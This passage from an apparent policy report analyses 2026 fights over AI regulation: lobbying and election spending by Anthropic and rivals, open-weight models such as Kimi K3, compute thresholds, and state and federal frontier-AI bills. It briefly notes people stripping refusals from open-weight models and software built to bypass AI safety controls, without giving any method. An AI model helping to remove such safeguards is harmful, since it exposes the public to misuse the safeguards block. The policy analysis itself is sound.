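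A company that only wanted protection would be unlikely to ask for those last terms, which expose Anthropic to more legal risk than a single federal law would. The size limits also exempt almost every startup and could exempt even a capable open-weight model. Training DeepSeek-V3, which outscored GPT-4, took only about a third of the compute set as the proposed threshold. Anthropic acknowledges that the compute needed for a dangerous model may fall and that a threshold based on abilities might eventually work better.

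The proposal would be harder for a large open-weight developer to meet, however. Its duties are the same for open and closed models, and Anthropic says an agency should hold equally capable models to the same standards. But the agency would judge a model's risk as released, with its safeguards active. An open-weight model could therefore fail where an equally capable closed model passes with the help of outside filters and monitoring, because users can remove any filters from the open-weight model. In extreme cases the agency could also require a developer to restrict access to a model already in use, which is impossible once the developer has published the weights.

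This clause is the strongest evidence in Anthropic's own documents for the accusation that its proposed rules would favour closed developers. The difference in treatment follows directly from the safety argument, because if filters reduce the danger, a model without them is more dangerous. The clause therefore isn't evidence of a hidden purpose, though someone who thinks the danger is small will see it as an unfair advantage.

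Anthropic had asked for governments to be able to stop dangerous models, through published tests and courts. The next day, 12 June, the US Commerce Department told the company to suspend foreign users' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, according to Fudan University's *Restricted Anthropic Frontier Models and Its AI Governance Framework* (2026). The two models were among the first to be stopped.

### The three measures of July 2026

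In his post of 27 July, at the height of the dispute over Kimi K3, Amodei asked for three things: limits on selling chips and chipmaking equipment to China, action against large-scale distillation, and compulsory safety testing of all sufficiently capable models. Anthropic says it has consistently advocated all three. This is true of chips and testing, which Amodei included in his 2023 testimony, but Anthropic added distillation later, when Chinese developers had come much closer to the American frontier.

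The post also differs from the June paper on which models should be tested. The June paper exempted any company below the size limits, however good its model was. In July Amodei wanted tests for every sufficiently capable model, and described the exempt ones as "less capable models, such as those from startups and academia". An open-weight startup with $300 million in revenue and $600 million in research spending that trained a model close to the frontier would have to have it tested under the July rules but not under the June rules. Whether Anthropic's proposals spare challengers therefore depends largely on which version lawmakers choose.

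Amodei's main fear is that an authoritarian government will build more powerful AI than the United States has, and he says the danger is the same whether or not the models are open. He supports chip controls and action on distillation to address that danger. He supports testing to address his secondary fear, that people will misuse powerful models for cyberattacks or biological attacks, and to address the models' possible alignment problems (failures to behave as their developers intend).

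Still, the first two measures would help Anthropic's business. The strongest open-weight models have mostly come from Chinese developers, so anything that slows those developers also slows the supply of cheap substitutes for Claude. Amodei writes that distillation can bring Chinese models to within a few months of American ones. Stopping it would therefore lengthen the American lead and the time in which Anthropic can charge a premium. *How Anthropic Became the AI Industry's Black Sheep*, an opinion article in The American Conservative, makes this commercial benefit the centre of its case. It accepts that Amodei does not advocate a ban, but argues that testing and a crackdown on distillation could severely restrict open models, and that American companies also distil each other's models.

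The signatories of the July letter also want distillation to be addressed, through targeted legal and commercial frameworks. Amodei says he supports the same measure. They disagree with him about testing and about whether openness helps defenders, which he doubts.

Some of the record from July directly contradicts the accusation. While the Trump administration was considering its blacklist, Amodei wrote that banning American businesses from using Chinese models would do nothing about misuse. A company that wanted protection from those models needed only to keep quiet or encourage the plan. Amodei published his post three days after the industry letter, though, when Anthropic was already under heavy criticism. The post shows what he was willing to commit to publicly, but it doesn't show what anyone at Anthropic had told officials before then.

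### Google and Meta

Google has attracted less suspicion, although it sells closed models, designs its own chips and rents computers to Anthropic. In its March 2025 suggestions to the White House, it asked for federal rules to replace differing state laws, objected to broad disclosure duties and warned that export controls could burden American cloud companies. It also argued that a developer often can't see or control what its customers do with a model. Opponents of SB 1047 made much the same argument for open weights. Google mostly asked for fewer duties on everyone, which would lower barriers for small competitors.

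Meta opposed SB 1047 and in July 2025 refused to sign the EU's voluntary code for general-purpose models. In a 2024 essay in favour of open models, Mark Zuckerberg wrote that giving the models away did not reduce Meta's revenue because selling access to AI was not its business. By April 2026 Meta was keeping its new Muse Spark model closed. The company's position on open release and its political spending have both followed its business plans. It announced $20 million for a political committee in California and $45 million for another that works on state elections, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Tech titans pour $50 million into super PAC to elect AI-friendly candidates* (2026).

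### What the defenders of open weights sell

The companies that publicly supported open models in July have just as much money at stake. Nvidia can sell chips to anyone who trains or runs a model, so it does better with thousands of customers running their own models than with a few large ones that can bargain over prices or design their own chips. Chip controls, one of Amodei's three measures, would directly reduce Nvidia's sales.

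Microsoft rents out computing power, sells access to models from many developers and owns a large stake in OpenAI, so it can profit whichever kind of model wins. In May 2023 its president, Brad Smith, proposed licences both for developers of highly capable models and for the data centres that run them. Three years later Microsoft's enthusiasm for licensing had faded, as OpenAI's had, and it signed a letter warning against premature restrictions.

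Palantir sells software that governments and businesses use to apply AI to their own data, so a cheaper model makes its product more attractive. On 1 July 2026 its chief executive, Alex Karp, attacked per-token pricing on CNBC. Palantir also announced that it would work with Nvidia to build custom open-weight models for American government agencies. Palantir signed the letter later that month.

Venture capital firms want the startups they fund to have cheap models and few legal duties. The Los Angeles Times reports that Andreessen Horowitz has invested billions of dollars in AI companies, including Cursor. Cursor's own coding model is based on Kimi K2.5, a Chinese model, so a ban on Chinese models would have hurt one of the firm's investments.

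The startups have another reason to resent Anthropic. In April 2026 it released Claude Design, which some saw as a competitor to Figma, a design company and Anthropic partner. Founders then began to worry that Anthropic would use its position as their supplier to take their customers, and some moved to open-weight models, according to Hindustan Times' *A Backlash Against Anthropic Is Brewing in Silicon Valley*, a republished Wall Street Journal report. These founders have good evidence about the danger of depending on one company, but no special knowledge of whether a model could help someone build a weapon.

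The July letter also asked the government to fund more computing power for startups and researchers. That would mean more orders for chips from Nvidia and quite possibly for cloud services from Microsoft, both of which signed the letter. Stigler expected industries to seek subsidies, among other favours, though the spending could still be good policy. Anyone who distrusts Anthropic's testing proposal because it would help Anthropic has the same reason to distrust this request.

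### Lobbying money

American companies have to disclose each quarter what they spend on lobbying the federal government. Anthropic first registered to lobby in 2023 and spent at least $50,000 in the third quarter of that year, according to Axios' *Tech lobbying watch* (2023). Andreessen Horowitz, also newly registered, spent $120,000, and Meta spent $5.1 million. In the third quarter of 2026, Nvidia reported $2.15 million, Anthropic $2.11 million and OpenAI $1.53 million, according to Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026).

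Those three figures add up to $5.79 million. The watchdog group Project On Government Oversight counted about $7.5 million for the same companies and quarter. Infobae attributes the difference to accounting methods. Nvidia uses a definition from the tax code, while the other two use the definition in the lobbying law. The companies' totals are therefore not strictly comparable, and Nvidia's tiny lead over Anthropic is not meaningful.

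These sums were records for OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia, but they were not large by the standards of the industry. Google regularly spends more than $3 million a quarter, and Microsoft has spent at least $2 million in every quarter since 2021, according to UA.News' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia set US lobbying spending records*. Anthropic spends a lot for a company its age. In the first half of 2026 it spent $3.53 million, compared with $2.22 million for OpenAI, according to PYMNTS's *AI Companies Ramp Up Lobbying Efforts Amid Pressure in DC* (2026), which cites the Financial Times.

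The filings list lobbying topics as well as spending. Anthropic lobbied on child safety online, export controls, the electricity costs of data centres and Trump's order renaming AI "superintelligence". OpenAI's list included copyright, cybersecurity assessments of frontier models, safety oversight and protection from antitrust law when competitors share information. Nvidia's included competition policy and export controls. As Exame points out, listing a topic doesn't show whether a company supported or opposed a given provision, and spending money isn't evidence that it got what it wanted.

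### Money in the 2026 elections

Much more money went into the midterm elections of November 2026. Most of it passed through super PACs, committees that can spend unlimited amounts on elections as long as they don't coordinate with the candidates. Two rival networks dominated:

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| What it wants | one national set of AI rules, with a light touch | stricter oversight of AI |
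| Main known donors | Marc Andreessen, Ben Horowitz, Greg Brockman of OpenAI | Anthropic |
| Raised | $125 million, by its own count | $80 million |
| Spent on the midterms | at least $54 million | more than $63 million |
| Candidates for Congress backed | 48 | 17 |
| Elected, in early results | 41 | 10 |

The spending and results come from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*, a republished Bloomberg report that uses Public First's own figure for its spending. Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election*, based on Federal Election Commission filings, found that half of Public First's $80 million came from Anthropic. That is about $40 million, roughly seven times what Anthropic reported for federal lobbying in the first nine months of the year.

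Official filings can't confirm the full $125 million, because Leading the Future's network includes a nonprofit arm that can run issue advertisements without naming its donors. The network's main committee reported raising only $50.3 million directly, according to HR NEWS (2026), in *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms*. The network's supporters include Palantir's Karp, according to Common Dreams' *Watchdog’s Online Tracker Shows Which Candidates Are Being Showered*. Brockman gave as an individual, so his donations are not proof of OpenAI's policy. He withdrew from a further $25 million donation in September, the month OpenAI asked for mandatory rules, according to a New York Times report cited in Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’*.

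The table shows spending on both sides of the regulation debate, although Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the nonprofit Alliance for Secure AI Action, told reporters that all the money was on the side of no regulation. In the best-known contest, Leading the Future spent $8 million against Alex Bores, who wrote New York's AI safety law, and Public First, which wanted more regulation, spent $15 million to support him. Bores lost the Democratic primary in June.

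The win rates are weak evidence of influence, because Leading the Future backed many candidates in safe seats. UA.News' *AI-linked committees spent $4.8m backing losing Graham* reports that Public First helped elect Scott Wiener, who wrote both SB 1047 and SB 53, by giving $3 million to a committee that supported him. A critic of Anthropic can fairly say that its money helped send to Congress the legislator whose first AI bill worried open-weight developers most.

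Neither network campaigned on open weights, however. They disagreed mainly over whether federal law should preempt state AI laws, and Leading the Future's advertisements were often about the economy or immigration and didn't mention AI. The spending shows that Anthropic is prepared to pay heavily for more regulation and that investors in its competitors will pay heavily for less, but not what either would do about a model like K3.

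### What researchers have found about industry influence

Academic studies of industry influence have mostly found companies pushing for weaker rules. For *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues held 17 anonymous interviews in early 2024 with AI policy experts from government, universities, think tanks and advocacy groups, mostly in the United States. They invited nobody who worked for a developer of general-purpose AI. They gave the experts a list of ways an industry can influence policy and asked which ones AI companies were using.

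Experts in 15 of the 17 interviews named agenda-setting, or steering what policymakers pay attention to. Direct advocacy came up in 13 and influence over academic research in 10. Most experts worried that companies would get weak rules or none, rather than strict rules that keep out competitors. Most also did not think companies had captured American AI policy so far.

Judgements of industry lobbying depend heavily on the observer's view of the public interest. One interviewee in the study by Wei and colleagues counted the industry's push for a broad open-source exemption in the EU's AI Act as an attempt to weaken the law. The signatories of the July letter would see the same exemption as a defence against concentration. The experts interviewed named 14 different goals for AI regulation, so they can be expected to disagree about which laws undermine those goals. The researchers also doubt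 the sincerity of some companies that accuse others of capture, including Andreessen Horowitz.

Seventeen interviews can show what informed people believed was happening, but not how often it happened or whether it worked. They also took place before California's legislature voted on SB 1047 and before Chinese open-weight models became a political issue.

In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) catalogued 249 instances of what they consider regulatory capture. Shaping public debate was one of the two most common categories. The companies most often argued that regulation stifles innovation, is red tape and harms the national interest. The University of Edinburgh's summary, *Study maps how 'Big AI' influences AI laws and oversight*, also lists lobbying, donations, retaliation against whistleblowers and the hiring of former policymakers by AI companies.

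The other most common category in the catalogue was avoiding the law, which included violations and disputed readings of copyright, privacy, labour and antitrust law. This makes the catalogue's definition of capture much wider than the usual one, because a company that infringes copyright may be breaking the law but hasn't made a regulator serve its interests. The total of 249 therefore overstates capture in the narrower sense. The findings still agree in direction with the interviews, since the arguments the researchers met most often were against regulation.

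*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which opposes a central government regulator, notes that in recent decades technology companies have seldom lobbied for rules to keep out competitors. It argues that the greater risk comes from professions threatened by AI, such as lawyers, teachers and doctors, which might use a regulator to protect themselves.

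Anthropic asks for more regulation than its competitors do and talks about danger far more. The Financial Times counted words in statements, social media posts and articles from the company and Amodei during 2026. About 5 in every 1,000 concerned risk, regulation or restrictions, compared with 0.6 for OpenAI and Altman, according to Ars Technica's *How Anthropic may have talked itself into an AI export ban* (2026). Vishal Misra, a computer scientist at Columbia University, told the Wall Street Journal that frightening the public gives Anthropic leverage to get regulation that favours it.

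The count confirms that Anthropic warns more often, but it can't show whether the warnings are true, sincere or profitable. It also combines words about danger with words about rules, so a company that publishes long policy proposals will score high for that reason alone. The warnings may have hurt Anthropic considerably in June 2026, when some technologists blamed them for the government's decision to bar foreigners from the company's newest models.

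### What private lobbying leaves unknown

Public documents aren't enough to establish what the companies ask for in private meetings. The Wall Street Journal's sources said both Anthropic and OpenAI had talked to Trump administration officials about Chinese open-weight models and potential restrictions on the companies behind them. The Financial Times reported that rules on whether developers publish their models' weights were among the main subjects of AI lobbying in the first half of 2026. Neither report makes clear what either company recommended. Anthropic might have argued for a blacklist, argued against one or only explained how distillation works.

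Reporters have learned about the companies' private lobbying on two occasions. OpenAI's requests to European officials were less friendly to regulation than Altman's testimony in Washington. Anthropic's 2025 campaign against federal preemption matched the position it later set out in a policy paper. One example from each is too little evidence to infer what the companies said about K3.

Some of the missing evidence may come out through freedom-of-information requests. The Commerce Department, which would have run the blacklist, has to answer them, though it can withhold trade secrets and internal deliberations. Congress and the president's closest advisers are exempt. If the department released its July 2026 correspondence with Anthropic and OpenAI, the public could see whether either company had asked for the restrictions that one later disowned and the other signed a letter against.

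## How legal thresholds and duties fall on open models

The companies' private lobbying may never be fully known, but the laws and bills that could reflect it are public. No state frontier AI law in the United States bans open weights. A law's effect on an open-weight developer depends on whether it covers the developer's model and, if so, whether the developer can still carry out its duties once other people have copies of the weights.

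### Compute, money and capability

Lawmakers have three main ways to decide who must comply. Most start with training compute, because a developer can measure it and predict before training whether a model will cross the threshold. But compute is only a rough guide to danger. DeepSeek-V3 outscored GPT-4 with less than a sixth of the compute, so increasingly capable models can stay below a fixed threshold.

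A threshold based on company size spares startups from costs they can't afford, but a small company can still train a dangerous model. A revenue test also counts income unrelated to AI, so it puts Meta and Alibaba in the same class as OpenAI, even though they have given models away while making their money from other businesses.

A threshold based on tested capability tracks the danger most closely. However, a developer can't know the test result until it has trained the model, and the result depends on how hard the testers try. Kimi K3 finished a simulated 32-step network attack in one of ten attempts, and a lawmaker would have to decide whether that counts as being capable of the attack. For an open-weight model, the lawmaker would also have to decide whether the test should use the published version or one that somebody has retrained.

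Most of the laws combine these measures. The most detailed American proposal is the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), H.R. 9925. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it on 23 July 2026, at the height of the dispute over K3. It starts with compute and then adds duties in tiers based on a company's revenue and AI spending over the previous 36 months. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) describes Illinois's law as similar to California's and New York's, except that only Illinois requires outside audits.

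| Law or bill | Models covered | Company size | Main duties | Status, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, California | over 10²⁶ operations, costing over $100 million | no line | safety plan, ability to shut down, yearly audit, no release at unreasonable risk | vetoed in 2024 |
| SB 53, California | over 10²⁶ | more duties above $500 million in annual revenue | report with each release, incident reports; larger companies also publish a safety framework | in force since January 2026 |
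| RAISE Act, New York | over 10²⁶ | above $500 million in annual revenue | published safety plan, incident reports within 72 hours | takes effect 1 January 2027 |
| SB 315, Illinois | frontier models, as in the two laws above | similar approach | similar duties, plus outside audits | passed in 2026 |
| EU AI Act, strictest tier for general-purpose models | over 10²⁵, or chosen by the European Commission | no line | testing, reducing risks, incident reports, security | in force since August 2025 |
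| FRONTIER Act, all frontier developers | over 10²⁶ | no line | report with each release, incident reports within 72 hours | pending |
| FRONTIER Act, large developers | same | over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending | the above, plus safety framework, yearly audit, registration | pending |
| FRONTIER Act, very large developers | same | over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending | the above, plus continuous outside assessment | pending |

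American compute thresholds have converged on 10²⁶ operations. Even a failed Utah bill, HB 286, used that figure, along with a $500 million revenue threshold, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). The EU's compute threshold is ten times lower, and a model that reaches it is presumed to pose large-scale dangers, which the EU calls systemic risk. The developer can argue that its model doesn't pose them, and the Commission can place a model below the threshold in the strictest tier because of its abilities or reach.

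The federal FRONTIER Act's spending test covers companies that a revenue test misses. A startup with $20 million in annual revenue and $1 billion from investors would never count as large under SB 53. Under the FRONTIER Act, its revenue would total $60 million over three years, so it would count as large once it had spent the full $1 billion on AI, provided it had trained a model above the compute threshold.

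Officials could raise the FRONTIER Act's thresholds by regulation but could not lower them. Raising them would make sense if frontier training keeps growing and the thresholds begin to cover ordinary models. But if better methods let developers build a dangerous model with 5 × 10²⁵ operations, only Congress could bring that model under the law. An earlier federal bill was stricter still and would have required a joint resolution of Congress for any new definition, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*.

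### Where a model like Kimi K3 would fall

A standard estimate of training compute is:

C = 6 × N × D

N is the number of weights the model uses for each token, and D is the number of tokens in its training data. Processing a token takes two operations per weight, one multiplication and one addition, and working out how to adjust the weights afterwards takes roughly four more. For DeepSeek-V3, N is 37 billion and D is 14.8 trillion, so the formula gives 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, which matches Epoch AI's figure.

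K3 has 2.8 trillion weights but reportedly uses only 104 billion of them for any one token. These are its active weights, and they are the ones that count, because the others do no work on that token. Each training token therefore costs about 6.24 × 10¹¹ operations. Dividing the legal thresholds by this figure gives:

- 10²⁵ ÷ (6.24 × 10¹¹) ≈ 16 trillion tokens
- 10²⁶ ÷ (6.24 × 10¹¹) ≈ 160 trillion tokens

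Alibaba said it trained its 2025 Qwen3 models on about 36 trillion tokens. Training a model of K3's design on that much data would take about 2.2 × 10²⁵ operations, more than twice the EU's threshold and less than a quarter of the American one. The model would face the EU's strictest duties for general-purpose models, but would probably not be covered by SB 53, the RAISE Act or even the lowest tier of the FRONTIER Act.

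The compute thresholds in American safety laws currently apply mostly to the largest closed developers, which counts against the claim that these laws are designed to suppress open competitors. This should also worry people who support the laws on safety grounds, since a model a few months behind the frontier could escape them entirely. The situation could change, because an open-weight developer that increases its training compute fivefold could cross the American threshold with its next model.

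### What the formula leaves out

The formula covers a single pass of training on existing text. Developers now also use a great deal of reinforcement learning, in which the model writes many answers and the developer trains it on those that score well. Writing a token takes about two operations per active weight, and training on it takes another six. This compute counts toward the totals in SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act. To reach 10²⁶ operations, the K3-like model in the example would need about three and a half times as much compute for reinforcement learning as for its original training. That is a lot, but outsiders can't rule it out from the formula alone, because they rarely know how much compute a developer has used for reinforcement learning.

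Distillation creates a bigger gap, because the compute that went into the original model doesn't appear in the total for the model trained on its outputs. New York's legislature tried to address this in the first version of the RAISE Act, passed in June 2025, which also covered a model distilled from a frontier model if the distillation cost more than $5 million in compute. The European Commission's guidelines instead count the compute a developer uses to generate synthetic training data.

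The formula also omits the extra compute needed to process very long texts and the compute used to run the finished model. A model that runs for longer on each question can solve harder problems without coming closer to a training threshold.

### The EU's open-source exemption

The EU gives open models a limited exemption. A developer that publishes the weights, the architecture and instructions for use under a free and open-source licence need not prepare the technical documents that other developers keep for regulators and business customers. It still has to respect copyright and publish a summary of its training data. The exemption does not cover models in the systemic-risk tier, so most models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations have the same duties whether they are open or closed.

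K3 would probably not qualify for the EU's exemption even if it were smaller. The Commission's guidelines exclude licences that require a separate commercial agreement for certain uses, and Moonshot requires one from large companies that want to sell access to K3. Such a requirement is one of the few ways an open-weight developer can recover some of its training costs from the companies that host its models. The exemption therefore helps developers with another source of money, such as a parent company or a government, more than those trying to support themselves with income from their models.

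### Which duties a developer can meet after an open release

Publishing information is the easiest duty for open-weight developers to meet. The FRONTIER Act requires a developer to publish a report on a new frontier model's intended uses, restrictions and risk assessments by the day it releases the model, and open-weight developers already publish much of this with their models. The bill also lists releasing weights as an example of a substantial modification, which requires a new report if the change calls for a fresh assessment of catastrophic risk. Moonshot began selling access to K3 eleven days before it released the weights. If the bill had covered K3, Moonshot would probably have had to write two reports, and the second would have had to cover the risks of losing control over the copies.

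Developers can also report incidents involving open models, though regulators will learn less from these reports than from those on closed models. The bill gives developers 72 hours to report a serious incident, starting when they learn enough to believe one has happened. A developer can't report an attack it never hears of, so this duty is lighter for open-weight developers than for closed ones. The bill partly makes up for this by letting the public report incidents too, which would include hosting companies and victims.

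The bill's list of incidents fits open models poorly. One item is unauthorised access to a model's weights, which hardly applies once the weights are public. Another is "loss of control of such model", which the bill doesn't define. Read literally, the phrase applies to every open-weight developer from the day of release. Congress surely didn't intend that, but a short definition would remove the doubt.

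Monitoring is harder, because a developer can't watch private copies. SB 53 and the two lower tiers of the FRONTIER Act avoid this problem by having large developers assess the dangers of their own internal use of a model, which an open-weight developer can do as well as any other. In the top tier, an outside organisation would also judge whether the company's risk monitoring and safeguards are adequate. An open-weight developer might fail that review because it can't detect most misuse. But the standard is whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, so the developer could cite the benefits of openness in its defence.

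An open-weight developer can't fully meet a duty to withdraw a model. Early versions of SB 1047 required developers to be able to shut a model down completely. After supporters of open models complained, legislators limited this to copies the developer controls. The EU's law lets the Commission ask a developer to withdraw or recall a risky model, which works far better for closed models. Representative Ted Lieu's proposed AI Kill Switch Act would require companies to "maintain a technical capability" to shut down their AI systems, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). If "their" systems include copies that other people have downloaded, the act would effectively ban the companies it covers from releasing open weights.

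Audits are feasible for both open-weight and closed developers. Under the FRONTIER Act, the yearly audit would check whether a large developer had followed its own published framework. An open-weight developer could write a framework that relied on testing before release instead of monitoring afterwards, as long as it met the government's minimum requirements. Outside experts could also check some of the developer's claims without its help, because they would have the weights.

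### When equal wording has unequal effects

The FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict any frontier model that presented an "imminent catastrophic risk". The wording is the same for open and closed models. A provisional order would last up to 45 days. A final order would last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it based on new findings.

Suppose the Secretary isn't sure whether a new model is dangerous. If the model is closed, the Secretary can wait for more evidence, because an order would still work next month. But if the developer is about to publish the weights, an order will work fully only before publication. The Secretary therefore has a reason to act sooner, and on weaker evidence, against the open release. That may be the right decision, but the same power would fall more heavily on open-weight developers.

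Under the bill, the Secretary must give a developer notice and a chance to fix the problem before issuing a provisional order, unless the danger is too urgent. The developer has ten days to ask for a hearing, the Secretary must decide within 30 days of the request, and the government has to show adequate evidence. Other federal officials, including the president, could restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk only through this procedure. The bill wouldn't stop a ban on Chinese models for other reasons, such as trade or data security.

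The bill's definition of catastrophic risk excludes information that people can already find in a similar form outside an AI model. This is close to the marginal-risk test, but with a fixed starting point. A developer couldn't defend a dangerous model by showing that the previous open model gave out the same information, which would stop open models from becoming very dangerous in small steps. For weapons, however, the bill covers only help that is "not publicly available", and a lawyer could argue that a rival's published model makes the help publicly available.

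Legislators can avoid most of the unequal burden by placing duties before release, when developers of open and closed models both have full control. They can limit withdrawal to copies the developer controls and require companies that host the model to watch for misuse on their servers. They should ask for different evidence before release for each kind of model. A closed model should be tested with its filters on, and its developer should prove that the weights are hard to steal. An open-weight model should be tested after someone with a realistic budget has tried to remove its safeguards, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss.

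Even careful drafting won't make open and closed models equally easy to release, because some models are safe only behind filters. Any further burden on open models, such as making a developer promise to recall files it no longer controls, improves safety only by stopping the release altogether. A legislature that wants to stop the release should say so and defend the decision.

### Who answers for a modified copy

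People have removed the safeguards from thousands of open-weight models, so a law has to specify who is responsible for the altered versions. SB 1047 would have left most of the responsibility with the original developer. Someone who retrained a covered model would have become its new developer only after using at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations and spending more than $10 million on them. For a model with as many active weights as K3, that means about 48 trillion tokens of additional training, and removing refusals takes a tiny fraction of that.

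The original developer would have had a duty to take reasonable care, but it would not have been liable for everything people did with those copies. It would still have had to plan for misuse by people it had no dealings with, which is why Meta and Andreessen Horowitz objected so strongly.

In the EU, a company that modifies a model becomes responsible for its changes, but not for the rest of the model, if the modification takes more than about a third of the original training compute. For the K3-like model trained on 36 trillion tokens, that means about 12 trillion more tokens. Most companies that adapt an open model would use far less. Anysphere, the maker of Cursor, probably passed the threshold with its Composer 2 coding model, since it said that only about a quarter of the model's compute went into the Kimi base.

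The American texts are vaguer. The FRONTIER Act's duties apply to an entity that has trained a model above the compute threshold, which seems to exclude a company that lightly adapts someone else's model. But the bill doesn't specify whether an altered copy still counts as the original developer's model for incident reporting. If it doesn't, a modified copy could cause serious harm that no one has a duty to report.

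An emergency order would also cover altered copies of the restricted model and new models trained in substantial part on its outputs. However, the order would bind only the developer, its affiliates and successors, and people who knowingly act together with them. It might bind a website that kept distributing the files for the developer, but probably not someone unconnected with the developer who had downloaded the model months earlier.

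Responsibility could also fall on people who make tools for removing safeguards. Crowell & Moring describe Senator Mark Warner's plan for a SAFE AI Act, which would ban software meant to bypass AI safety controls. The ban would spare the original developer, but safety researchers use the same software to find weaknesses, and much of it is ordinary code for retraining models. A ban that depended on the maker's purpose would be fairer but harder to enforce.

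Dividing the responsibility seems most reasonable. The original developer can predict that somebody will remove the model's refusals, so it should answer for releasing a model that is dangerous without them. It can't predict every later use or stop a well-funded group from adding new abilities. Whoever makes those changes should answer for them, if a court can find that person.

### What federal law would leave to the states

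Federal preemption of state AI laws is already contested. On 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year freeze on state AI laws from a larger bill. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order telling the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). An executive order can't repeal state laws, so they remain in force unless a court or Congress overrides them.

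Obernolte and Trahan tried a narrower approach in June 2026. Their first draft would have overridden state laws on AI development for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The Institute for Law & AI, a legal research group, argued that Congress should not pass the draft as written, but that a version with narrower preemption and stronger federal powers would be an excellent first step. After the July revision, the institute's Charlie Bullock called the new bill "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced", though he still saw flaws, according to Capitol Releases.

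The July bill would override state rules for AI developers on disclosures about catastrophic risk, outside audits and incident reports. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office names the laws of California, New York and Illinois as the bill's targets. States could still protect children, regulate how businesses use AI and enforce laws that apply to everyone. The bill no longer has the three-year limit, so the preemption would last until Congress changed it.

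The bill could leave an open model like K3 with almost no American safety rules. The model would fall below the federal threshold, and states might not be allowed to regulate it. The bill's preemption clause refers to any AI model, but the bill defines catastrophic risk in terms of frontier models, so a court might decide that states could still regulate smaller ones.

*Congress moves at tech pace*, an online commentary on the bill, points out that nothing ties the preemption to the federal duties. If a court struck down the disclosure rules, the state laws could stay blocked with no federal rules in their place. The author thinks adding one sentence to the bill would fix this.

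Industry groups want federal preemption because companies would have a single set of rules. In Keith (2026), *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, Matt Schruers, who heads a trade group for technology companies, argues that conflicting state laws cost small businesses the most. His argument is reasonable for state AI laws in general, which cover everything from chatbots to hiring. It is much weaker for the frontier laws, because they rarely apply to small companies and their compute thresholds are the same.

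On 19 November, Trahan's office published an outline of a new version in which the federal rules would be a minimum, overriding only weaker state laws. Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) raises the question of who would decide which state laws are "more protective".

The July text would stop states from requiring developers to get approval before release when the requirement concerns catastrophic risk, but under a federal minimum, a state could argue that compulsory approval is more protective and should stand. One large state could then keep a model's open weights from being published anywhere, because a developer can't release them in 49 states and keep them out of the fiftieth. Whether the new bill would allow this depends on its wording, and Trahan had not released the full text by the end of November.

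### The federal bills in December 2026

Congress had not passed a frontier AI law by early December. Obernolte had hoped for a hearing in November and thought a combined AI package might reach a vote in December, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). The midterm elections then gave Democrats control of the next Congress, with majorities of at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

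Unpassed bills lapse when a Congress ends, so Trahan would have to reintroduce hers in January. Lau and colleagues cite a Politico report that she may go ahead without Obernolte, who had not agreed to her changes. Her changes would weaken preemption, widen incident reporting, and add disclosure and audit duties for AI systems that help build their successors. The bill still wouldn't cover a model like K3 unless she also lowered the compute threshold.

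A separate Senate draft could affect open models more directly. *A Senate bill would let Washington block AI models, Reuters reports* (Stan, 2026) describes talks on the bill between Republicans John Thune and Ted Cruz and Democrat Amy Klobuchar. The bill would require developers to aim to prevent catastrophic risks when designing models, and would let the government block the release of models it judged unsafe. Companies could challenge these decisions in federal court. The bill would cover the most capable models and override state AI laws.

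The account rests on two Senate aides, a lobbyist and another unnamed person, and the senators had published no text by mid-September. If the power to block applied to the release of model weights, its effect on open developers would depend almost entirely on the threshold. Reuters named only Google, Anthropic and OpenAI as American companies with models advanced enough to qualify. A threshold that high would not cover today's open-weight models, though more advanced ones could later reach it.

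The new majorities make some safety bill more likely, but Democrats can't pass one alone. They are four votes short of the 60 normally needed to end debate in the Senate, and well short of the two-thirds in each chamber needed to override a presidential veto. Trump's administration has spent a year fighting state AI laws, so it will be difficult to persuade him to sign a bill that protects the strongest of them. Republicans who favour preemption could demand it in return for their votes.

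The states don't have to wait for Congress. Doug Fiefia, the Republican who wrote Utah's failed bill, plans to reintroduce it in the coming session. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, just before the new Congress meets.

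## Who tests the models and how companies may coordinate

When a law requires safety tests, someone must still choose the tasks, the conditions and the pass mark. Those choices can determine which companies may sell their models, so whoever designs the tests has much of the control that the two sides are arguing about.

Kimi K3 succeeded in one of ten attempts at a simulated network attack, while the two best closed models succeeded in six and seven. Which models pass such a test depends on the tester's rules, and a reasonable person could defend any of the following. If passing meant never finishing the attack, all three models would fail. If the tester allowed up to three successes, only K3 would pass. If the tester left the closed models' outside filters on but removed K3's safeguards first, the closed models might pass and K3 might fail.

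### Four ways to organise the testing

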